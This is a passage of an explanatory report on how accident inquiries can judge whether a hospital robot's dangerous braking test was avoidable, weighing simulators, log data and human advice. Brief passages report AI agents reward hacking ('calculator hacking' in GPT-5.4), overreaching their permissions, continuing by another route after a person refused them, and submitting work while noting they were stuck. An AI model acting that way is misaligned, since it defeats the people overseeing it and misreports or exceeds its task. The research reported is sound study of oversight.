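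In the test most relevant to the ramp, Zhang and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, made a policy much less successful. In 95 percent of the comparisons on the same set of tasks, the world models understated how much the policy's success changed. A hospital that used such a model to compare a dry ramp with a damp one might therefore see a small difference where the real one was large. Nobody has tested this for floor friction, and simulators based on equations may do better.

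Investigators can't judge a simulator's accuracy by watching its output. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), earlier research established that developers should check a simulator against paired measurements from real trials instead of trusting it because it looks realistic. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) argues that simulation alone can't support rigorous statistical conclusions about real performance, and combines many simulated runs with a relatively small number of real ones. This weakens an investigator's claim that a simulator would have made the braking test unnecessary. If nobody had ever braked on the new coating, developers may have needed that test to check the simulator.

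Similar evidence exists for language models, whose developers can check forecasts against very many real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They then counted how often the newer model misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their main predictions before looking at how the model had behaved after release, so knowing the outcome could not influence the predictions.

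Predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An underestimate that large would make a 2 percent risk of injury look like 0.1 percent.

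They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Simulating an agent that uses software tools is especially difficult because a tool's response may depend on the state of the outside world. Testing an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the systems it will use, has the same problem. If an agent deletes a customer's files because a live database responded unexpectedly, an investigator has to ask whether the sandbox's database would have done the same.

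Williams and colleagues also say that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This claim is more credible than an engineer's recollection would be, because it rests on an automated search. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they made the claim, whereas they made the GPT-5.4 predictions without knowing the results. Those predictions are therefore the better guide to what the method can reveal in advance.

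### When failing to vary the friction is a fault

The low r of 0.09 came mostly from the assumption that the hospital could try only two scenarios. A developer may find that limit hard to defend, because software can generate scenarios automatically. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), for example, tests robots in many generated scenes instead of one careful copy of a real room. If each extra run costs a fraction of a cent, an engineer doesn't need to guess which of ten failures will happen.

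Friction is an obvious thing to vary, and for a braking test the reason is visible in the basic physics. A robot that brakes as hard as the floor allows while going down a ramp stops after a distance of:

d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

Here v is the robot's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), θ is the angle of the ramp and μ is the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor. The table shows the result for a robot moving at one metre per second down a ramp that drops one metre in every twelve.

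| Friction (μ) | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 cm |
| 0.2 | 44 cm |
| 0.1 | 3.1 m |
| Below about 0.083 | Never stops on the ramp |

An engineer who tried only the first value would see a harmless test, but trying all four would show that the robot might run all the way to the bottom. Neither approach would require accident data, a repaired simulator or even knowing the coating's actual friction.

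These calculations could show the danger, but not the stopping distance the robot was trying to learn, which depends on the friction of the new coating. Nobody had measured that friction. The sensible response to the danger might be to keep people away from the bottom of the ramp and then run the test. In that case the braking test was necessary, and the mistake was running it near a porter.

Varying the friction changes several parts of r. Suppose it raises the chance of including the right scenario to 0.95 and the chance of reproducing the slide to 0.9. The chance that someone acts on the result might fall to 0.5, because every ramp fails at some value of friction and engineers learn to expect failures. Then r is about 0.43, and the expected saving is $855.

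Whether omitting the variations was a fault depends on how much they would have added to the cost. If the hospital had no simulation of the ramp and needed to spend $1,000 to set one up, an expected saving of $855 would not have justified it. If the hospital had already set one up to try two scenarios, varying the friction for another $20 would have raised the expected saving from $180 to $855, so leaving friction out was a clear mistake. It was also a mistake for the developer if, as before, simulation cost it only $200 per ramp.

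Running more simulations doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. If every video from Vista had an independent 9 percent chance of showing a real collision, at least one of 20 videos of the same scene would show it 85 percent of the time. But for some scenes, Vista may leave the collision out every time, and then a thousand videos would be no better than one. More videos also make a false alarm more likely. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of 20 independent videos of a safe scene would show a collision that never happens.

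Even thousands of runs can't cover everything. Ten conditions with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, so engineers still have to choose which conditions to vary. An investigator can avoid judging that choice with hindsight by looking for a reason to vary the condition that doesn't depend on the accident. There was a clear reason to vary friction, because the robot was trying to learn the result of a formula in which only speed, slope and friction vary from one ramp to another. If the robot had stopped normally and the porter had been hurt because he tripped over a dropped bag of linen and fell into its path, it would be much harder to argue that somebody should have simulated the bag.

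## What existing data could have shown beforehand

After the accident, an investigator searches the fleet's logs and finds that another robot's wheels once slipped on a freshly coated floor. The data therefore contained a sign of the hazard, but r depends on whether an engineer who didn't know what to look for would have recognized the hazard from the data.

### Three slips among 153 anomalies

Suppose monitoring software had flagged 153 anomalies in the logs before the braking test. Three were wheel slips, one on the coated floor and two on spilled water. The other 150 were flat batteries, blocked doors and similar trouble. An engineer had time to follow up ten anomalies and picked them at random. The chance of missing all three slips was:

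(143/153) × (142/152) × (141/151) ≈ 0.82

The review would therefore have about an 18 percent chance of coming across at least one slip, but only a 6.5 percent chance (ten in 153) of coming across the most informative one, on the coated floor. After the accident, the investigator can find all three in seconds by searching for "slip".

A competent engineer wouldn't pick at random, though. Even before the accident, the planned brake test was a reason to start with anomalies involving wheels, brakes or motors. If there were 30 of these, including the slips, ten picked at random from them would include at least one slip 72 percent of the time. A bad ranking could do worse than chance. If the company ranked anomalies by how long they kept a robot out of service, a half-second slip would rank below every flat battery, and a review of the top ten would miss it.

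The engineer would also have had to connect the slip with new coatings, and someone would have had to act on the warning. The table gives these steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and uses the same 2 percent risk of a $100,000 injury.

| How the engineer chooses | Chance of meeting a slip | r | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 153 at random | 18% | 0.07 | $144 |
| Ten of the 30 on wheels, brakes or motors | 72% | 0.29 | $576 |
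| Searching for "slip" | 100% | 0.40 | $800 |

If following up ten anomalies cost $300, only the ranked review was worth doing. Investigators who considered only a random review would wrongly conclude that the trial was justified, when it could have been avoided.

The last row may also be a fair standard, because "slip" is a natural word to search for before a braking test. If the search and follow-up cost $100 and there was an even chance that an engineer would think of it, the expected saving was $400, so somebody should have run the search. But if the software had filed these events as "odometry mismatch", meaning that the wheels had turned further than the robot had moved, an engineer searching for "slip" would have found nothing. In that case, the investigator may know the right term only from tracing the accident backwards.

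### Signals and noise

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American intelligence could read Japanese codes and had many warnings of danger, yet the attack came as a surprise. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) explains this by distinguishing *signals*, evidence of a particular danger, from *noise*, the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them. On her account, the Americans had the relevant material but also far too much that was irrelevant.

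The 150 other anomalies are noise that hides the slips. A signal can also be ambiguous once someone has found it, because it often appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose the logs contain slips before 90 percent of the braking tests that injure someone, but also before 60 percent of those that end safely, since robots occasionally drive through spilled water. Finding slips then multiplies the odds of an injury by 1.5, which raises p from 2 to about 3 percent. With r at 0.3, that is still too low to justify the $1,000 simulation. An engineer who found the slips and interpreted them correctly could therefore have been right to go ahead without simulating.

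An investigator can't learn the 60 percent figure from this hospital's logs alone, but could roughly estimate it by counting the slips in the logs of hospitals where the robots stopped normally.

Signals also arrive over time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must choose between alerting a decision maker and waiting to learn more. An engineer who read about one slip and waited for a second may have made the same kind of choice. Waiting may still have been a mistake, but the investigator should judge it by the number of slips on file at the time, without counting later ones.

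### What radiologists see on a second look

Hospitals keep old scans, so when doctors diagnose a cancer, radiologists can check whether the tumour was already visible on an earlier scan that was read as normal. Studies of this kind come close to measuring the difference between a sign that was merely present and one that would have revealed the cancer at the time.

*In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* covers women who turned out to have breast cancer. Reviewers labelled 19 percent of the earlier mammograms as showing clearly visible tumours, but only 12 percent when they judged without clinical information. Even 12 percent may be too high for routine screening, where nearly all the women are healthy, because a batch of difficult cases probably made the reviewers more alert. At least two readers had missed each tumour in normal conditions. For reasons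 like these, the paper warns against automatically counting the 19 percent as screening errors.

The gap was wider for breast cancers that showed up on chest CT scans. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* found 84 such cancers, of which the original radiologists had reported only 35.7 percent. Three radiologists then reread the scans knowing that the patients had later been diagnosed with breast cancer, and reached accuracies of 81.3 to 90.1 percent. The comparison isn't exact, since accuracy can also include correctly clearing healthy tissue. The original readers didn't know the outcome and would have found these cancers only incidentally. An engineer who last read the robot logs to find out why batteries kept running flat would likewise probably have noticed signs of a coming accident only incidentally.

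Sometimes people recognise a warning in old data and the harm still happens. *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?* (Tokgöz Akyıl, Abalı and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 patients with lung cancer, 76 of whom had earlier chest images. In 30 patients, the review found abnormalities that nobody had recognised. But in 22 patients, doctors had already seen the lesions and warned of possible cancer, and further evaluation was declined.

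Radiologists also have a category for signs that were visible but not good enough to act on. *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening* calls a finding a "minimal sign" if it was non-specific or didn't justify calling the woman back. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* separates missed cancers from those that were visible but not actionable and those that reviewers couldn't reasonably see even when they knew about the cancer. An accident inquiry could borrow these categories. A log line reading "wheel slip, 0.5 seconds" is probably a minimal sign, while one that also records a new coating and a near miss with a nurse would have justified a call to the facilities manager. But the reviewers in both studies could use information about the later cancer, so hindsight may have led them to classify some minimal signs as missed cancers.

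Finding something in an old record after the event is fairly ordinary. *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* searched 135,251 examinations and found 941 reports, or about 0.7 percent, in which a finding was visible in retrospect. Such findings can still be expensive in court. Lehner and Yeo mention a malpractice suit in which the plaintiff received more than $800,000, although the defence argued that nobody could have read the image correctly without first knowing where the cancer was.

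None of these percentages can be carried over to robot logs, but they support the earlier warning against treating the heeding step as certain.

### When no robot had braked there before

The logs may contain nothing at all about braking hard on a damp new coating. Researchers in *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains agents from recorded data alone, call this a lack of *coverage*. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a basic version of the condition for estimating how well a new plan would work:

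π_D(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new plan takes action a in situation s, and π_D(a | s) is the probability that the agents that produced the data took that action in that situation. If the plan is to brake hard on a damp new coating and the robots in the data never did so, the condition fails, however many gentle stops the data contains.

Coverage can also be thin. Jiang and Xie measure it by dividing how often the plan reaches each combination of situation and action by how often the data does. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient, C. In their main guarantee, the possible error grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of records. If hard braking on a new coating makes up 20 percent of the plan but 0.1 percent of the data, C is at least 200. The same guarantee then takes at least 200 times as many records as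 with data that matched the plan.

Adequate coverage doesn't ensure a good answer either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that covering the best plan is necessary and sufficient for learning a nearly optimal one. But Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists a setting where such coverage isn't enough, because the agent has to generalise across many situations and the only other assumption is that its model can represent the value of a single plan. An investigator can therefore use missing coverage to show that nobody could have answered the question directly from the logs, but can't infer from good coverage that an answer drawn from them would have been correct.

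An agent that consults data with poor coverage may get a confident wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such agents can assign unrealistically high values to actions missing from the data, because no record exists to correct the estimate. Learning from records avoids the danger of trying things, but it can still be unsafe because the agent can't check its extrapolations. World models trained on safe driving had a similar problem with crashes. A common remedy is *pessimism*, which makes the agent assume that poorly covered actions will turn out badly. A pessimistic robot might have refused to brake on the ramp, which would have protected the porter, but it still wouldn't have learned its stopping distance.

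### Carrying a result over from another floor

Data from other cases can replace the missing data if there is good reason to think the same rule applies. Jiang and Xie show that estimation can still be possible when C is infinite, provided the old and new cases share features that the data cover well. On the ramp, the shared feature could be friction.

Suppose the logs showed that a robot had braked as hard as it could from one metre per second on the same coating in a flat corridor, and had stopped in 51 centimetres. The stopping formula from the simulator section gives a friction coefficient of 0.10 for that floor. With the same friction, the stopping distance on the ramp is 3.1 metres, as calculated earlier. An engineer could therefore have predicted the danger from the logs even though no robot had braked on a coated ramp.

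The prediction assumes that the corridor and the ramp were equally slippery. If the corridor's coating had dried for a week and the ramp's was still damp, the real stopping distance on the ramp would be much longer than predicted. Small measurement errors also change the prediction a lot. If the stopping distance in the corridor had been 57 centimetres, the estimated friction coefficient would have been about 0.09 and the predicted stopping distance on the ramp 7.7 metres.

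A gentle stop would have been much less useful, because it shows only that the floor had enough grip for gentle braking. A careful fleet produces mostly gentle stops, so its logs may be especially poor evidence about hard ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage in offline learning as "inherited, not constructed".

Without an assumption that connects the cases the data cover to those they don't, existing data may give only a range of possible results. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that, in studies of cause and effect, when some cases had no chance of appearing in the data, the size of an effect can't in general be determined without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, calculate the range by combining an estimate for the covered cases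 with the best and worst possible results for the others.

To adapt their method to the fleet, suppose that 95 percent of stops are on floors where robots have braked hard, and that they slid 1 percent of the time when they did. No robot has braked hard on the floors where the other 5 percent of stops occur. If every robot braked hard at every stop, the overall rate of slides would be between 0.95 percent and 5.95 percent. That range could help the developer plan for the fleet as a whole. But the robot needed the rate for one untested floor, with a damp new coating, and there the range is 0 to 100 percent.

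Jiang and Xie note that some systems deliberately include a little random exploration so that their records will be useful later. But those records could include hard braking on the coating only if a robot had braked hard on it. An investigator who says the developer should have collected better data is therefore arguing that someone should have run the trial earlier, perhaps on an empty ramp, which concedes that someone needed to run one.

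### The Challenger O-rings

A well-known dispute about what existing data could have shown concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A presidential commission concluded that hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber O-rings didn't seal properly in the cold. The case raises the same question about existing data, although the launch wasn't a trial in the sense used here, since its purpose wasn't to learn how O-rings behave in the cold.

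In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of 23 shuttle launches before Challenger, which found strong evidence that O-ring problems were more common at low temperatures. They estimated that the chance of catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at the launch temperature of 31°F, and would have been at least 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

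The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at about 53°F, so the 13 percent figure comes from extending a curve 22 degrees beyond the data. A bench test in early 1985 gave some physical reason to extend it. An O-ring lost contact with the surface it was meant to seal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But O-rings had held in four ground firings between 47°F and 50°F. Before the launch, an analyst could reasonably have predicted greater danger in the cold, but should have had little confidence in any exact probability.

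In 1997 the designer Edward Tufte went further, arguing that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had the right theory but presented it badly to NASA the night before the launch. None of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. If they had drawn the right chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* even claims that passing along Tufte's chart would have saved the astronauts.

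Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied in 2002 with the ethicist Wade Robison and two other co-authors. They say the engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two earlier flights, so they couldn't have drawn Tufte's chart that night. Boisjoly had asked for launch air temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received nothing. They also say Tufte plotted the wrong thing. He scored damage to the O-rings, whereas the engineers mainly feared *blow-by*, in which hot gas gets past a ring that hasn't sealed. Both flights with known temperatures had blow-by, but it left blacker soot, and much more of it, on the 53°F flight than on the 75°F one.

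Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but if his account of the missing temperatures is right, Tufte's criticism of the engineers fails. Tufte is still right about the statistics, because judging whether cold causes damage requires comparing damaged flights with undamaged ones. A chart of blow-by instead of damage would likewise have to include the flights without blow-by. According to the reply, Tufte also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. Even if he did, the two differed by 11 degrees on one of the known flights and 3 on the other, while the forecast of 26°F to 29°F was at least 24 degrees below anything in the flight record.

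The organisations have less excuse than the engineers for the missing temperatures. The reply argues that calculating O-ring temperatures for every flight would have taken a lot of work and wasn't worthwhile while nobody thought temperature mattered. But Boisjoly had suspected the cold since January 1985, a year before the accident. The engineers also suspected other causes, including the putty in the joints and the pressure used in leak tests, so temperature wasn't as obvious as it looks now. Even so, it was on a written list of things to check, and NASA could presumably have found the air temperatures for 24 launches with little effort. If a complete chart had a 10 percent chance of delaying the launch until the weather reached 60°F, by the statisticians' figures it would have cut the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point, which was well worth the work with seven lives at stake.

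It is much less certain that the chart would have persuaded anyone. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". The engineers had already recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. Their managers at first accepted this advice, then approved the launch after NASA asked them to reconsider.

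## What a human adviser could have said beforehand

Good advice can go unheeded, as it did before the Challenger launch, so an inquiry that says the robot should have asked the facilities manager about the ramp needs to show more than that she had a phone. The claim assumes that:

1. The robot had a reason to ask.
2. Someone was reachable in time.
3. The question would have mentioned the relevant condition, here the new coating.
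4. The adviser knew the answer.
5. The robot would have followed it.

Whether the robot had a reason to ask affects whether it deserves blame. A robot that saw nothing unusual had no more reason to ask about this ramp than about any other. The other four conditions determine r, the chance that asking would have stopped the robot. Suppose there was a 0.9 chance that the manager was reachable, but only a 0.2 chance that the robot would mention the coating, because its standard request gave little more than a location and a manoeuvre. If it did mention the coating, there was a 0.7 chance that she would recognise the danger and a 0.8 chance that the robot would then obey her. Then r is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.10.

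Asking would therefore have failed nine times in ten, but with a 2 percent risk of a $100,000 injury, it would still have saved $200 on average. If asking cost $50, counting the manager's time and the robot's wait, the robot should have asked. At that cost, asking was worthwhile as long as its chance of working, r, was above 2.5 percent, even though the developer could truthfully say that the call would probably have changed nothing.

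### Noticing that there is something to ask

In tests, agents often fail to notice the gaps they need to ask about. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a human. The models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14 percent.

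Newer models have since replaced these models, and the "human" was another language model. It supplied a missing fact only if the question asked about that fact and otherwise called the question irrelevant, whereas a helpful facilities manager might volunteer more.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions without access to the databases. It then asked about 11 percent of the gaps, down from 61 percent, because it had to start work to find out what it didn't know. The robot might similarly have had to brake gently at the top of the ramp before it had any reason to ask about the floor. An investigator who says the robot should have asked before doing anything may be assuming it already knew something it could learn only by trying.

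Sometimes an agent notices a problem and carries on. In 45 percent of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. If the robot's log contains "surface not recognised" a minute before the braking test, the investigator can show from the log, without relying on the accident, that the robot had a reason to ask for advice.

Developers can measure how readily their agents ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in when they hand a decision to a person, and that model size doesn't predict when they do. Two models from the same family had thresholds 38 percentage points apart. Telling a model the stakes and letting it reason at length brought its choices close to optimal. These were yes-or-no predictions with known stakes, so the decision about the ramp would be harder. Still, a developer who never checked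 when its robot asks for help could be at fault even if the robot worked as designed.

The robot could also have looked for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search records, ask a busy person or get on with other work. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records. Suppose there was an even chance that the maintenance records mentioned the coating, and that a search would find an existing entry 60 percent of the time. The first search had a 30 percent chance of success, the second had about 17 percent if the first failed, and the third had about 8 percent if both failed. A robot that had searched twice therefore had a stronger reason to ask than one that had not yet looked.

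Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can work while it waits. If the robot could have delivered linen on the flat corridors until the manager replied, waiting would have cost little, and $50 may be too high for c.

### Reaching someone who gives the right answer

A power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. Their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

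The chance of reaching an adviser can therefore fall when many agents need one. An investigator who calls the facilities manager on a quiet afternoon and gets an answer within a minute learns little about how quickly she could have answered on a morning when contractors had coated six ramps and every robot had a question. The investigator also can't assume that she would have taken the ramp question first. Wang and colleagues prove that the best order for answering depends on all the questions waiting, so the investigator would need to see the whole queue.

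The operator may still be to blame for the backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. If the hospital could have foreseen the busy morning but didn't arrange for someone else to answer, it is still at fault, even though the manager's absence excuses the robot.

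An adviser who answers promptly can be wrong. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

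The car had a reason to ask, reached someone, asked about the right condition and followed the answer. But it had already stopped, so the answer made its behaviour worse. A facilities manager could likewise wrongly tell a hesitating robot that the ramp is fine. So c should include the harm caused by wrong answers as well as the manager's time.

The wording of a request matters as much as the person who reads it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A robot's request for "permission to brake on ramp C" would also be accurate but leave out what the manager needs to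 judge it. An investigator should therefore find out what the robot's requests looked like before estimating how the manager would have answered one.

### When approval becomes automatic

People who review agents' requests catch some bad ones. In a randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve actions as the agent worked let through 96 of the 238 that overreached and stopped the other 60 percent. Stopping that many would be very useful on the ramp, but a short experiment can't reproduce months of answering the same prompt.

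*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Automatic approval is common in ordinary use too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, automatically approved everything in about 20 percent of sessions. Anthropic's summary, reposted by the investment professionals' body CFA UK, gives the share for experienced users as over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than just paying less attention.

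Other evidence suggests that attention does fade. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving prompts without scrutiny, a core weakness of asking people to confirm actions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach.

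Suppose the hospital's robots ask about so many routine manoeuvres that the manager approves almost everything without reading it, and r falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The expected saving from one more request is then $40, less than the $50 it costs, so asking is no longer worthwhile even though the risk on the ramp hasn't changed.

This excuses the robot more than its developer, who chose how often the robots ask. Suppose the fleet plans 1,000 braking tests a year, 100 of them on new surfaces, and each test has the same 2 percent risk.

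| What the robots ask about | Requests | r | Saving per request after its cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every test | 1,000 | 0.02 | −$10 | −$10,000 |
| Tests on new surfaces only | 100 | 0.10 | $150 | $15,000 |

An inquiry could accept that one more request would have been pointless that morning and still fault the developer for making requests pointless.

The records may show whether approval had become automatic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. If the manager approved each of her last 300 requests within two seconds and without asking a question, an r of 0.02 is plausible, whatever she now believes she would have done.

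### "I would have said no"

Suppose the facilities manager tells the inquiry that she would have refused the braking test. She may be sincere, but she now knows what happened to the porter, and hindsight can distort her memory of what she thought that morning. The investigator has probably also asked her about a damp new coating at shift change, whereas the robot might have asked only about "ramp C". Refusing on the day could also have delayed medicines for the wards, which she doesn't have to weigh now.

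Her statement that she would have refused is weak evidence, mainly because she would probably say so whether or not it was true. Suppose the chance that she would have refused was 30 percent before she spoke. If 95 percent of managers who would have refused say afterwards that they would have, and 70 percent of those who would have approved say the same, her statement raises the chance only to about 37 percent.

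Messages sent before the accident are better evidence, because the accident can't have influenced them. Suppose the manager had emailed the porters at eight that morning to keep trolleys off the ramp until Thursday. If 40 percent of managers who would have refused the test send such an email, but only 5 percent of those who would have approved it do, the email raises the chance that she would have refused from 30 to about 77 percent. The investigator should also read her other emails, because if she sends the same warning about every floor that contractors touch and still approves tests there, this one is only weak evidence that she would have refused.

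Her answers to similar earlier requests are also useful. If she refused two of 40 requests to test brakes on unfamiliar floors, 5 percent is a reasonable first estimate of how often she would refuse. But if both refusals were among the six requests that mentioned a fresh coating, she refused a third of the comparable ones. Six requests is a small sample, but they are more like this case than the other 34 are.

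If there are no earlier requests, the investigator can put the question to advisers who haven't heard about the accident, which is a simple form of outcome-blind review. Since the robot never asked, someone has to reconstruct the question, ideally by running the robot's old software on that morning's data and having it write the request. The advisers should also get whatever the manager knew about the building that day. Mixing the request with routine ones would make it harder for them to guess that something went wrong.

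Suppose three of 20 fresh advisers refuse. That suggests a refusal rate of 15 percent, although with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. Multiplying 15 percent by the earlier chances of reaching the manager (0.9) and of the robot obeying (0.8) gives an r of about 11 percent. Nearly every refusal rate in the range puts r above the 2.5 percent at which asking was worth $50, so the inquiry could reach a verdict without a precise estimate.

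### Advice tested by replay

With software agents, researchers can test whether advice would have changed the result. Canale and Soulis did this in *ReplayRCA* (October 2026), using language models as the advisers. Other models handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Their failures were honest mistakes, such as overlooking a memo or a correction.

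An adviser chooses one step in a run and one replacement action. The researchers restore the office to its exact state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the same worker finish the task alone, five times. They then repeat the procedure with the worker's original action as a control. The score is:

success rate with the changed action − success rate with the original action repeated

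The control matters because workers sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. In one case about compensation for a late delivery, an adviser changed the refund amount. The worker then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of the five control runs, so the advice scored −60 points. Seven other advisers changed the worker's final email, which raised its successes from one in five to all five and scored 80 points.

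Canale and Soulis compared advice given after the fact with advice given live. After the fact, the adviser saw the whole run and knew it had failed. A live adviser saw only the run so far, didn't know how it would end, and could replace one action just before the worker did something irreversible. The table shows the average gain on 62 runs that had failed, and how often the live advisers intervened on these and on 25 runs that had succeeded.

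| Adviser | Gain after the fact (points) | Gain live (points) | Intervened live, 62 failing runs | Intervened live, 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 62 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly better when it knew the run had failed (p = 0.002, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance). An inquiry that gave it the full log and told it about the failure would have overestimated how much it could have helped during the run by nearly half. That would raise r on the ramp from 0.10 to about 0.15 and the expected saving from $200 to about $295. The robot should have asked in either case, but if asking had cost $250, the overestimate would have led the inquiry to conclude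 wrongly that the robot should have asked.

The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference, though 62 runs may be too few to detect a gap of several points. The live advisers intervened on almost every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone, and their interventions often worked. People could therefore recognise many of these mistakes without hindsight. An investigator who blames hindsight bias for every claim that an adviser would have helped will excuse some avoidable trials.

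But the failures were probably easier to recognise than a slide on a ramp, because the researchers kept only mistakes that the worker made repeatedly. They were also more common. In the live test, 71 percent of the runs were heading for failure, whereas only 2 percent of the braking tests would injure anyone. If an adviser caught every dangerous braking test and objected to 12 percent of the safe ones, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with the successful runs, it would raise 20 justified objections and about 118 needless ones over 1,000 tests. People might soon ignore both kinds.

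Advice after the fact and live advice also aren't perfectly comparable, because advisers could choose any step after the fact but only steps before irreversible actions when live. That probably doesn't explain much of GPT-6.1 Sol's gap, since 90 percent of its valid choices after the fact were steps where it could also have acted live. Canale and Soulis point instead to the kind of help it gave. When live, it intervened early, and 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs made the worker read something, which left the worker free to repeat its mistake. Similarly, a robot whose manager tells it to check the floor before braking can still misjudge the floor.

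These results come from one simulated office, with models in place of people, and a single worker model produced 41 of the 62 failures. They can't show how often a facilities manager would have noticed a slippery ramp, but the method could help an inquiry estimate whether the robot would have followed her advice. Suppose investigators restore the robot's software to its state before the test, add a message that the coating stays slick for two days, and let it decide 20 times. It calls off the braking test in 16 of those runs, and in four of 20 control runs without the message. The message therefore stopped about 12 of the 16 tests that would otherwise have gone ahead, or 75 percent. Using 0.75 instead of the raw rate of 0.8 lowers r to about 0.09 and the expected saving to $189, so the robot should still have asked.

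## How to reconstruct the decision fairly

An inquiry into the ramp can borrow from aviation investigators, who have spent decades judging decisions whose results they already knew. Dekker's *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) describes three errors investigators make when looking back on an accident, and five steps for recovering how the situation looked to the people in it.

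### What goes wrong when investigators look back

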